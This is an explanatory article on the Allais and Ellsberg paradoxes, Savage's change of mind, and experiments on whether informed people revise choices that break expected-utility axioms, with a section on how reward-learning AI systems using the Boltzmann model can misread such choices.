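# Whether informed people revise their biased choices, and what this means for AI systems that learn human values

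## What is the difference between a biased choice and a mistaken one?

In economics and psychology, a bias is a systematic departure of choices or judgements from a stated standard of rationality. Systematic departures lean one way, so they do not cancel out as random slips do. A biased choice may be a mistake, or the standard may be wrong. Since the 1950s, researchers have investigated which is the case by showing people the standard, the argument for it or their own inconsistency, and seeing which choices they keep. The answer also matters to engineers, because many AI systems learn what people want from their choices, and a biased choice can cause such a system to infer the person's values incorrectly.

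The best-known example is a pair of problems that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, restated them in dollars:

- Problem 1: Gamble 1 pays 500,000 dollars for certain. Gamble 2 pays 2,500,000 with a probability of 10 per cent, 500,000 with 89 per cent and nothing with 1 per cent.
- Problem 2: Gamble 3 pays 500,000 with a probability of 11 per cent and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 pays 2,500,000 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise nothing.

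Many people take Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Savage explained that Gamble 1 is attractive in Problem 1 because the chance of a very large fortune does not make up for even a small risk of ending with nothing. In Problem 2, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better. In *The Allais paradox*, a history of the problem, Mongin (2019) counted five studies from 1968 to 1979 in which between 27 and 61 per cent of subjects broke the standard theory on such problems. The 61 per cent figure came from a study with specially tuned numbers, and most of the others were between 27 and 42 per cent. The pattern is a bias because most of the people who broke the theory chose the equivalents of Gambles 1 and 4, while few chose the opposite pair, 2 and 3.

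### Why no utility function fits the pair

The standard theory is expected utility. A person who follows it gives every outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, adds up the products and takes the option with the largest total. The theory leaves the numbers to the person, who may care far more about the first half-million than about the next two million. Even so, no set of numbers yields the common pair. Write u for utility and m for a million dollars. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, means:

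u(0.5m) > 0.10 u(2.5m) + 0.89 u(0.5m) + 0.01 u(0)

0.10 u(2.5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5m) + 0.89 u(0)

Take 0.89 u(0.5m) from both sides of the upper line and 0.89 u(0) from both sides of the lower one:

0.11 u(0.5m) > 0.10 u(2.5m) + 0.01 u(0)

0.10 u(2.5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5m)

These contradict each other whatever the numbers are. Caution about money cannot explain the pair, because u can already represent any degree of caution.

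Each subtraction removes an 89 per cent chance of a prize that both options offer. Savage justified ignoring such shared chances with the sure-thing principle, which holds that outcomes that are the same whichever option a person takes should not affect the choice. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Savage turned the principle into an axiom, a basic rule that a theory of rational choice requires all choices to satisfy. The closely related independence axiom applies to gambles with stated probabilities. Under this axiom, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, should not change which of the two a person prefers.

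### Savage changes his answer

Savage himself made the common pair of choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Allais put the two problems to him during a lunch break at a Paris conference in May 1952, where Savage was presenting his axioms. His answers violated those axioms. Savage later redrew the four gambles as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

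| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, both gambles in each problem pay the same. Savage therefore looked only at tickets 1 to 11, where both problems offer the same choice between half a million outright and ten chances in eleven of two and a half million. He preferred the half-million, which meant choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, as before, but also Gamble 3 over Gamble 4. He reversed his second answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original pair of choices.

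He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, hardly looks different. The man then realizes he was wrong, because if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

It is hard to say what mistake Savage made. Dietrich and colleagues consider several possibilities. He had not misread the gambles, because Allais had stated every prize and probability. His self-control had not failed, and he had not made a slip in a chain of reasoning, since his first answers were immediate. His answer changed because the gambles were described differently. When they are given as percentages, people are led to compare a 90 per cent chance of nothing with an 89 per cent chance, which seems a trivial difference, but when they are given as tickets, people are led to compare a 1 per cent chance with no chance at all. Savage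 trusted the answer he reached with the tickets because he approved of that way of looking at the problem, which was also how his own theory represented choices. The car radio example does not help much, since Savage never explained why the man should trust the comparison of 93.85 with nothing over the comparison of the two totals.

The table is also not quite neutral. It lines up the losing tickets in Gamble 3 with those in Gamble 4, which Allais's wording did not do. This alignment cannot matter under Savage's axioms, but it can under theories in which people care about what they would have won had they chosen otherwise. Savage also could not tell from the contradiction alone which answer to drop. He could have restored consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1. He decided based on his preference for the safe half-million, and another person might have the opposite preference.

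### Allais keeps his

Allais did not think these answers needed correcting. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), he said the paradox existed "in appearance only" and attributed the answers to a preference for security close to certainty. He objected that expected utility is based on the average of the psychological values a gamble might bring and leaves out how widely they spread around that average.

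Mongin finds two arguments in Allais's early writings. The first is that a very prudent person has a reason to take a guaranteed large sum, and that reason does not apply in Problem 2, where nothing is guaranteed. The second is more general and directly challenges the sure-thing principle. It holds that the value of each chance within a gamble depends on the others. Eleven tickets worth half a million each matter differently to their holder depending on whether the remaining 89 also pay half a million or pay nothing. Savage's procedure depended on setting those 89 tickets aside, so anyone who accepts this argument will find his table irrelevant.

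Allais meant this as a claim about rational people. On Mongin's reading, Allais's rational person thinks a choice through, follows general rules that he is ready to defend, and does not change his mind when an opponent challenges him. Mongin takes the two arguments to show that a rational person may choose Gambles 1 and 4. He doubts that, without more information about the person choosing, they show it would be irrational to choose otherwise. This is a weaker conclusion than Allais sometimes suggested, but it still means that an observer shouldn't assume everyone who makes this common pair of choices has made a mistake.

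Savage likened flagrant departures from his axioms to slips in logic, but he also imagined a critic who rarely makes such slips, knows the axioms and defies them because they offend his taste. "I don't see how I could really controvert him", Savage wrote. He could reply only that he felt uncomfortable when he found his own preferences inconsistent. He also held that anyone who keeps the Allais pair after thorough deliberation "must abandon, or modify, the principle".

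Savage's answers at lunch were his first choice, the one a person makes before any explanation, argument or confrontation. His answers after working through the tickets were his informed choice, the one a person makes after seeing the bias and an argument about it. A mistake is a choice the person would not keep after understanding what it implies, so taking Gamble 4 was a mistake for Savage. An intentional violation is a departure from a rule of rational choice that the person understands and stands by. Someone who shares Allais's view and takes Gambles 1 and 4 shows the same bias as Savage, but the choice is an intentional violation rather than a mistake.

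This distinction resembles a test from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss. Under the test, behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. The result depends on the person, so Savage's change of heart is evidence only about him. Someone else might follow every step with the tickets and then find that the new preference fades, or that the old one returns as soon as she sees percentages again. Experiments to find out how many people reverse as he did began in the 1960s.

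### How a value learner reads a choice

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on the result. What it infers is a reward function, a numerical description of how much a person values each outcome, much like u in the algebra above. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the usual method in a general form. The learner observes a choice, assumes that the person is roughly rational but makes random errors, and works back to the rewards that would make the choice likely. The assumption about the person is the Boltzmann model:

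P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person took, P(c | r) is the probability that she takes it if her reward function is r, and r(c) is the reward of that option. For a gamble, r(c) is the expected utility, which is the average reward of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The sum Σ runs over every option c′ she had, so that the probabilities add up to one, and exp is the exponential function. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the best option approaches one. If one of two options is better by one unit of reward, she takes it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and more than 99 per cent when β is 5.

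The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior belief P(r) about which reward functions are plausible, multiplies it by P(c | r) after seeing the choice, and rescales the result so the probabilities sum to 1. This shifts probability toward the reward functions under which the choice was likely.

Much of the training of today's language models relies on this model of choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. With only two options, the formula reduces to what economists call a binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Developers typically fix β at one value (Horter, Markham and colleagues, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026), so they treat every departure from a person's rewards as noise of the same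 strength.

The Allais pair does not look like noise. In the formula, the gap in reward between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2 is 0.11 r(0.5m) − 0.10 r(2.5m) − 0.01 r(0), and the gap between Gamble 3 and Gamble 4 is the same. So whatever the reward function and β, the model gives the safer gamble the same probability in both problems. It also makes the common pair, 1 and 4, as likely as the rare pair, 2 and 3. Suppose a woman faces each problem a thousand times and always takes Gambles 1 and 4. The model's best fit is a probability of one half for every gamble, which means either that she is indifferent within each problem or that she chooses by coin toss. Neither is true of her, and more data of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong fit.

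This weakness extends well beyond gambles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if a model cannot explain behaviour even when the rewards are known, a learner using it cannot recover the right rewards from behaviour alone. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), inference suffered badly when the simulated person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise. In many cases it became much better once the learner assumed the right type of bias, even with the details wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, gives evidence that a learner can approximate many known biases as noise if it estimates β from the data, and that the worst harm comes from setting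 β too high. Estimating β therefore makes the learner safer. But with the Allais pair, a learner that estimates β can still only treat the woman's choices as a coin toss or infer that she was indifferent, so it misses the consistent pattern in what she chose.

A learner can misread her values in two ways, and one is to treat a mistake as a value. Suppose its designers give it a richer model in which certainty itself can have value. It now predicts her choices perfectly and picks Gamble 4 for her whenever Problem 2 comes up. If she is like Savage, she would have switched to Gamble 3 after a few minutes with the tickets, and on ticket 1 the learner's choice costs her half a million dollars.

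A learner can make the opposite error without trying to correct anyone's choices. Suppose it uses the plain Boltzmann model and sees only Problem 2. She consistently chooses Gamble 4, so it infers that she values a 10% chance of the large prize more than an 11% chance of the smaller one. When asked to act for her in Problem 1, it picks Gamble 2. If she is like Allais, it has given up a certain half-million for a gamble that may leave her with nothing, and has overridden a concern for security that she would defend against Savage's arguments. If it had seen only Problem 1, it would have made the reverse mistake and picked Gamble 3 for her in Problem 2.

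Some designers deliberately correct for bias. Horter and colleagues have a language model judge how likely it is that a person's verdict reflects a cognitive bias, and they lower β for suspect verdicts so that these count for less in training. They assume that people hold true preferences which bias can obscure. This assumption suits their leading example, in which most people who read about Linda, a former student activist, think it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Their test questions also came with one answer already marked as correct or least biased, but Problem 2 has no such answer. A language model that applied expected utility and was given the person's choice in Problem 1 might well flag a choice of Gamble 4 as biased. Discounting that choice would bring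 the learner closer to what Savage wanted on reflection, but would discard part of what Allais cared about. Before seeing the tickets, a follower of Savage and a follower of Allais could have made exactly the same choices, and mathematical proofs show that a learner cannot tell from behaviour alone which of the two it is serving.

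## Do people change risky choices when given an argument or a second look?

Savage reversed one of his answers and Allais would have kept both, so people who make the same choices at first can respond differently to the argument against them. The decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon pioneered experiments on how other people respond to such arguments. In his 1968 study, business executives made a set of choices, read arguments for and against five postulates of decision theory, and discussed the postulates with him for about half an hour before they could revise their choices. Most of the choices agreed with the postulates either at the start or after the discussion, according to Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020).

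That result seems to favour Savage, but people can also learn which answer an expert prefers during a half-hour discussion. Researchers call it a demand effect when people change their behaviour to please or obey the experimenter. Later researchers replaced MacCrimmon's discussion with short written arguments and found much less agreement with the axioms. Herbert Moskowitz (1974) had students make Allais-type choices that affected their course grades, then read one argument on each side. Their answers moved slightly towards expected utility.

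### Slovic and Tversky's written arguments

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published the best-known version, also in 1974. Their 29 subjects answered two hypothetical problems. One was Allais's, and the other came from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. In 1961 Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, took up the difference between risks with known probabilities and uncertainties without them. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. Someone draws one ball, and the subject chooses a bet in each of two problems:

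- Problem A: win 100 dollars if the ball is red, or win 100 dollars if it is black.
- Problem B: win 100 dollars if the ball is red or yellow, or win 100 dollars if it is black or yellow.

Many people bet on red in Problem A and on black or yellow in Problem B, because those bets have known chances of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. A yellow ball pays the same whichever bet they take, nothing in Problem A and 100 dollars in Problem B, so under the sure-thing principle it should not affect their choice. No probabilities are consistent with both choices. If b is the probability of black and y is the probability of yellow, choosing red in Problem A implies that 1/3 > b, but choosing black or yellow in Problem B implies that b + y > 1/3 + y, and so b > 1/3.

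Savage never really responded to this challenge in print. According to the economist Zappia, he defended the axioms in private letters as a standard for rational choice, but said he would carefully consider a more realistic set if his critics could produce one.

After answering both problems, Slovic and Tversky's subjects read an argument against their own answers to the Allais problem. The 59 per cent who had given Allais's answers read a case for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read a case for Allais's answers by a fictional Dr A. When they chose again, most people in both groups kept their answers. Dietrich and colleagues note that Dr A persuaded slightly more of his readers than Dr S did, but only about 17 people read Dr S and 12 read Dr A, so a few people choosing differently could have reversed that ranking.

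In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people the arguments for and against the axiom before they chose, and asked them to rate each one. They rated the argument against it as more compelling in both problems, yet in the Allais problem most of them made choices consistent with the axiom.

People might also keep a choice because they have not understood the argument against it, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Eli (2017) trained subjects in the independence axiom, in a rule based on Allais's reasoning, and in a third rule opposed to Allais's pattern, then tested whether they understood all three. Among those who did, the largest group made Allais's choices.

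### Humphrey and Kruse repeat the test with 147 people

Slovic and Tversky's sample was too small for statistical tests, and no money depended on the answers. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, credit Humphrey and Kruse (2024) with validating the old result to modern experimental standards. Humphrey and Kruse recruited 147 people at the University of Osnabrück to take part online. Each made 32 choices between lotteries, and a computer picked one choice at random to be played for real money. The average payment was 13.05 euros.

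Two of the problems tested the sure-thing principle. Each offered a safer and a riskier lottery, displayed as a strip of tickets numbered 1 to 100. Within each problem, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under both lotteries. A person who follows the principle takes the safer lottery both times or the riskier lottery both times. In Allais's pattern, a person takes the safer lottery in the first problem and the riskier one in the second. The reverse pattern also breaks the principle, but Humphrey and Kruse knew of no argument in its favour.

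Subjects first answered these two problems among 28 others. They then saw their two answers again with an argument for choosing differently, which was Savage's for those who had broken the principle and Allais's for those who had complied. They were told that they did not have to follow the economists and that no answer was right or wrong. Then they made the two choices again.

| First choices and argument read | Complied afterwards | Allais's pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards |
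|---|---|---|---|
| 60 broke the principle and read Savage's argument | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| 87 complied and read Allais's argument | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| All 147 | 86 | 50 | 11 |

Savage's argument led 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle to follow it, and Allais's argument led 31 of the 87 who had followed it to violate it. The number of violators hardly changed, from 60 to 61, or about 41 per cent of the sample both times, but the mix of violations changed a great deal. At first the two kinds were about equally common, so the choices showed no systematic bias in Allais's direction. Afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and 11 showed the reverse, so the arguments had produced a systematic departure from expected utility.

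Savage's argument accounts for part of this. Of the 32 people whose choices it changed, 16 had started with Allais's pattern and 16 with the reverse. It therefore removed many violations of the reverse kind, which nobody defends, while Allais's argument produced new violations of the kind he defended.

The evidence that Allais's argument persuaded people is stronger than the evidence that Savage's did. Someone who complies and then changes one answer at random could end up with either pattern of violation, but 31 of the 33 people who stopped complying ended up with the pattern Allais recommended. A similar check isn't possible for Savage's argument, because a person who has violated the principle will comply if she changes either answer, for any reason. Some of the 32 who started complying may simply have answered differently the second time. Every subject read an argument, so there is no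 comparison group to show how many would have switched without one.

Obedience to the experimenter is another possible explanation. Humphrey and Kruse point out that people who only wanted to please would have followed both arguments equally often, but 53 per cent followed Savage's and 36 per cent followed Allais's. This rules out only the simplest kind of obedience, since people might defer more to the argument that sounds more authoritative. Kruse ran a separate, more convincing experiment in which some subjects saw only the argument against their own choice and others saw both arguments. The two groups were equally likely to switch.

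Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais was right and that breaking the principle can be reasonable, but their data support a narrower claim. Only 17 people showed Allais's pattern both before and after reading the case against it, which makes them the clearest candidates for intentional violation. By comparison, 54 people complied with the principle both before and after reading the case against compliance. The 31 who adopted Allais's pattern are harder to classify, because nobody then showed them Savage's argument to see whether they would switch back. If a person follows whichever argument she read last, her informed choice depends on the order in which she reads the arguments. The experiment also used only one set of prizes and probabilities, and the size of the Allais effect varies with both.

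Their follow-up, *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes* (2025), extends the method to another of Allais's problems, the common ratio problem. A typical version first offers a choice between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, then a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both, but many people take the certain 3,000 and then the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Summarizing both studies, Herweg and colleagues write that participants often kept the choices that broke the axiom and regarded them as reasonable in the circumstances. In their own experiment, which also asked people which axioms they endorsed, about 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional.

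### Confronting people with their own answers

Any argument reflects its author's opinion. Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid this influence by showing people only their own inconsistent answers. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later to do it again.

All the choices came from one decision tree. In one version, option A gave the student $100,000 a year to spend from age 65. Option B was a risky investment that was equally likely to do well or badly by age 50. If it did well, the student could lock in $150,000 a year or take an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it did badly, she could lock in $72,000 or take an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. The students saw the same options in seven formats, which should make no difference to their choices under expected utility theory. One format showed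 a single decision by itself, another showed the whole tree, and another reduced each plan to a list of final amounts and their probabilities.

Benjamin and colleagues designed the formats so that each differed from the next by one small step. Together the steps amount to the independence axiom, which is hard to grasp as a whole, but each step is simple enough to need no explanation. When a student had answered differently in two neighbouring formats, the computer showed both answers and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The student could keep both answers, change either one or swap them. As a check, the computer asked the same question about pairs of answers that already agreed.

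Students who took part in both sessions made their answers consistent in 46.0 per cent of the conflicts. They changed only 1.9 per cent of the pairs of answers that already agreed, so being asked did not in itself make them change their answers. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number. Random answers would give 50 per cent. Circular choices (A over B, B over C and C over A) fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the possible number.

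When the students revised their choices, they said 45.7 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake. Another 38.4 per cent of the time, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted, which is different from correcting a mistake. When they refused to revise, they said 56.8 per cent of the time that the two situations really did differ, and 24.9 per cent of the time that they liked some of the options equally. Someone who is indifferent between two options can pick either one without making a mistake or breaking any rule.

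One kind of inconsistency with expected utility did not decline, although the others did. Some students chose differently for age 50 when they had given up the safe option A to get there than when A was never on offer. The rate of these conflicts was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that regret may be involved, since a person who turned down a sure income may feel differently about a later loss. They tested one model in which people measure gains and losses against the income they gave up, but the students' choices did not fit it.

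It is also easier to become consistent within a session than to form a settled preference. If the students had been uncovering fixed preferences, their final answers in the two sessions should have matched much better than their first answers did. The match rate rose only from 68.1 to 72.2 per cent, which is more than chance would explain but small compared with the fall in inconsistencies.

### Riskier choices without a greater taste for risk

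When students resolved a conflict, they moved more often to the riskier of their two answers. It would be natural to conclude that reflection had made them bolder. Benjamin and colleagues reached a different conclusion by fitting a model in which a person takes the safer option when

x + e ≥ k

Here x is the logarithm of her risk aversion, k is the value of x at which she would find the two options equally good, and e is a random error that averages zero. If x is below k, she prefers the risky option and takes the safe one only when a positive error is large enough to outweigh that preference. As her errors shrink, she chooses the risky option more often, even though her taste for risk has not changed.

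The estimates fit that account. Average risk aversion did not change systematically from one round of revision to the next, but the errors became smaller. Average risk aversion was low enough that most students would have chosen the risky options if they had made no errors. An adviser who ignored the errors in their first choices would have thought them more cautious than they were.

This explanation depends on the model's assumption that everyone's true preferences obey expected utility, which makes every circular choice an error. Under that assumption, the revisions look like noise shrinking around a stable taste for risk, but the model can't show that people who keep breaking an axiom are wrong to do so. The students were also young and were choosing imaginary incomes decades away.

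### Choosing again with no argument at all

If much of the change comes from people making fewer errors, they should become more consistent even when nobody points out a conflict. Several experiments have tested this by letting people choose again. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) had subjects make Allais-type choices over a series of rounds. Choices converged on expected utility when subjects could both think the problems over and see how their gambles turned out, and converged less when they could only think. Seeing the outcomes also teaches subjects how winning or losing a gamble feels, so reflection alone does not explain the stronger effect.

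Breig and Feldman (2024) had people make the same 25 risky choices twice and then offered them the chance to revise some of them. The revisions made the choices more consistent with a single stable set of preferences, and more alike across the two rounds. Gaudeul and Crosetto let people change their minds continuously for 20 seconds. Their subjects' first answers showed the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is plainly worse than an existing one makes the existing one more popular, but their final answers did not.

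The largest change came in an experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, five times each, with no feedback and no argument. Participants could also decline to choose, at a small expected cost. Between the first round and the last, the share whose choices fitted expected utility nearly doubled, to 40 per cent, and participants decided faster. Those who learned to choose consistently scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who did not.

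Some choices that look inconsistent are not errors, because a person who likes two lotteries equally may pick one the first time and the other the next. When Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for such ties, about a fifth of the subjects made choices consistent with expected utility across all 75 decisions. About half of these subjects revealed at least one tie between different lotteries.

These results are weaker evidence about Allais's problem than the headline figure suggests, because Dohmen and Gerasimou deliberately avoided the extreme prizes and probabilities that produce the Allais pattern. Their two tests of independence used pairs of lotteries with equal average winnings, so that intuition would not favour either one. Practice made people more consistent on hard, closely balanced choices, but this doesn't show that it would lead them to give up a strong preference for a guaranteed prize.

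### How much of the revision is noise?

Noise can even produce what looks like a strong Allais-type bias in someone whose underlying preferences have none. Suppose a man facing the common ratio problem obeys expected utility apart from random Boltzmann errors, with β equal to 1. In the first pair, the safe option is better for him by 2 units, so he takes it 88 per cent of the time. The second pair divides every chance of winning by four, which reduces the gap to half a unit, so he takes the safer option only 62 per cent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities shows that he will follow the Allais pattern, safe then risky, on 33 per cent of occasions and the reverse on only 7 per cent.

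That argument does not apply to the original Allais problem, where the gap between the options is the same in both pairs. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues also found, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, that noise does not explain either the common ratio effect or the common consequence effect, which is the pattern in the original problem. They used a method that separates noise from preference without assuming a particular theory of choice or form of error, and a systematic preference for both patterns remained in their data.

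A second look probably reduces random error, judging by the retirement gambles and the repeated menus, and this makes people look more rational by almost any standard. It may also lead some people to give up a systematic preference, as it did with Savage, but the evidence for that is weaker. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, the preference for Allais's pattern became easier to see after an argument led people to abandon the opposite choices.

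### Must anyone else follow Savage's reasoning?

A defender of the sure-thing principle could reply that people who keep Allais's pattern have not reasoned as carefully as Savage did. Dietrich and colleagues examined whether careful reasoning would be enough, by breaking his change of mind into four stages:

1. He reacts to the gambles as Allais stated them and finds that he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.
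2. He looks at the ticket table. Supposing that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Supposing that one of the others comes up, he does not mind which he has.
3. He reasons from these two attitudes, using the sure-thing principle, to a preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4.
4. He now holds two opposite preferences about the same gambles, and the older one disappears.

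Only the third stage involves reasoning. The preferences in the first two are immediate reactions, each to a particular way of displaying the gambles. The conclusion in stage 3 starts from the reaction in stage 2, so it cannot be more secure than that reaction, which is not obviously better than the one in stage 1.

The fourth stage matters most for other people. Dietrich and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that reasoning can lead a person to form a new attitude but cannot delete an old one. Savage dropped his preference for Gamble 4 and kept the new one because he approved of the ticket table, since nothing in his reasoning determined which of the two he would keep.

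Someone without that approval can reason carefully and still leave the path at stage 2 by preferring the bigger prize, at stage 3 by rejecting the sure-thing principle as Allais did, or at stage 4 by giving up the new preference instead of the old one.

Dietrich and colleagues regard Savage's change of mind as a real correction by his own standards, and as an example of how a person can reason towards a rule of rational choice. But they object to treating it as proof that other people who choose as he first did have made an error. Savage would probably not have given up the rule just because most experimental subjects rejected it. He could have kept arguing for it with people who had thought as carefully as he had and disagreed.

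## Do people correct choices that break rules they want to follow?

Savage reversed his answer to fit a rule he had already adopted. Most people in the experiments above had not adopted a rule beforehand, so someone who changed an answer after reading an argument for the sure-thing principle may have been applying her own standards or deferring to someone else's. To distinguish these possibilities, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey. They then set problems that tempt people to break those rules, and showed each person where her lottery choices conflicted with the rules she had endorsed. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, earned about 14 dollars each for an hour's work.

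### Six rules and their opposites

The rules were six axioms. In plain words, with A, B and C standing for lotteries:

- Transitivity: a person who takes A over B, and B over C, also takes A over C.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a person who takes A when A, B and C are on offer also takes A when only A and B are on offer.
- First-order stochastic dominance, or dominance for short: if A gives a better chance than B of reaching some sums of money, and at least as good a chance of reaching every other sum, the person takes A.
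- Independence: a person who takes A over B also takes a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C. A mixture is a draw that leads to one lottery with some probability and otherwise to the other.
- Branch independence: if two mixtures share a part, replacing that part with something else in both of them does not change which one the person takes. Allais's pair of answers breaks this rule as well as the sure-thing principle.
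- Consistency: a person who takes A over B once takes A over B every time.

Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a "control" rule that has the same structure but the opposite conclusion. Under control-transitivity, a person who takes A over B and B over C gets C rather than A. Under control-consistency, a person who takes A over B gets B the next time. Hardly anyone has a good reason to want such rules, but someone who accepts rules to please the experimenter, to save effort or out of confusion should accept the controls about as readily as the axioms. They also included six rules linking unrelated lotteries, to make subjects less likely to notice the pairs.

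Each rule appeared as a diagram with a written description underneath. Coloured circles in the diagram stood for lotteries, which could be any with prizes between 0 and 30 dollars. After at least 30 seconds, the subject decided whether she wanted the rule to choose for her or wanted to choose for herself, and money depended on the decision. Suppose she accepted transitivity and a dice roll selected that decision for payment. She would choose between A and B and between B and C. If she chose A and then B, she would automatically receive A in the comparison between A and C. If she had refused the rule, she would choose between A and C herself.

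The instructions told subjects to refuse a rule if they could think of situations where it would not choose their favourite option. A person who wanted to follow an axiom only some of the time could therefore refuse both the axiom and its control. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider this a demanding test of support for a rule, since people generally dislike having choices made for them.

Next came 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck modelled them on problems in which earlier subjects had often broken the axioms. One of the dominance problems was:

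- Lottery A: a 10 per cent chance of $1.25, a 5 per cent chance of $9 and an 85 per cent chance of $9.75.
- Lottery B: a 5 per cent chance of $1.25, a 5 per cent chance of $1.50 and a 90 per cent chance of $9.75.

Lottery B is Lottery A with two improvements. Half of the chance of $1.25 becomes a chance of $1.50, and the $9 prize becomes $9.75. But someone comparing the two lists line by line sees two good prizes in A and only one in B. Of the about 99 people who had endorsed dominance, 59 chose A.

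In the last part, a screen showed participants each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their lottery choices. In one example, a person had endorsed independence of irrelevant alternatives. She chose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switched to the chance of $6 when the chance of $7 was not offered. The screen showed which circles in the diagram matched her choices and that the rule would have led to a different choice. She could change either lottery choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Her original choices could still count for payment, as could the revised ones.

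### What people did with the conflicts

About 85 per cent of subjects endorsed each axiom on average, and about 10 per cent endorsed each control. Sixty per cent endorsed all six axioms, and 65 per cent endorsed none of the controls. Blind acceptance of rules therefore explains little of the support for the axioms in this group.

People who had endorsed an axiom did not follow it more often than people who had refused it. They broke it in 30 per cent of the problems that tested it, and the others broke it in 24 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Among people who endorsed dominance, 85 per cent broke it at least once. But Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked the problems to produce as many violations as they could, so these rates are a poor guide to how often people break the rules in ordinary life.

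There were 468 violations by people who had endorsed the axiom in question. In 218 of them, or 47 per cent, the person kept the rule and changed her lotteries to fit it. In 59, or 13 per cent, she dropped the rule and kept her lotteries. In 37 per cent she left the conflict standing, and in the last 3 per cent she made some other change. Nielsen and Rehbeck broke the results down by axiom:

| Axiom | Endorsed it | Violations by endorsers | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed lotteries to fit the control rule |
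|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 3 of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 6 of 42 |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0 of 22 |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 2 of 8 |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 7 of 29 |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 7 of 16 |
| All six | 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 25 of 124 |

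The last column covers people who had accepted a control rule and then made choices that broke it. They changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 25 of 124 cases and dropped the rule in 44. Among conflicts that people resolved one way or the other, they favoured the rule in 79 per cent of those involving an axiom, but in only 36 per cent of those involving a control rule.

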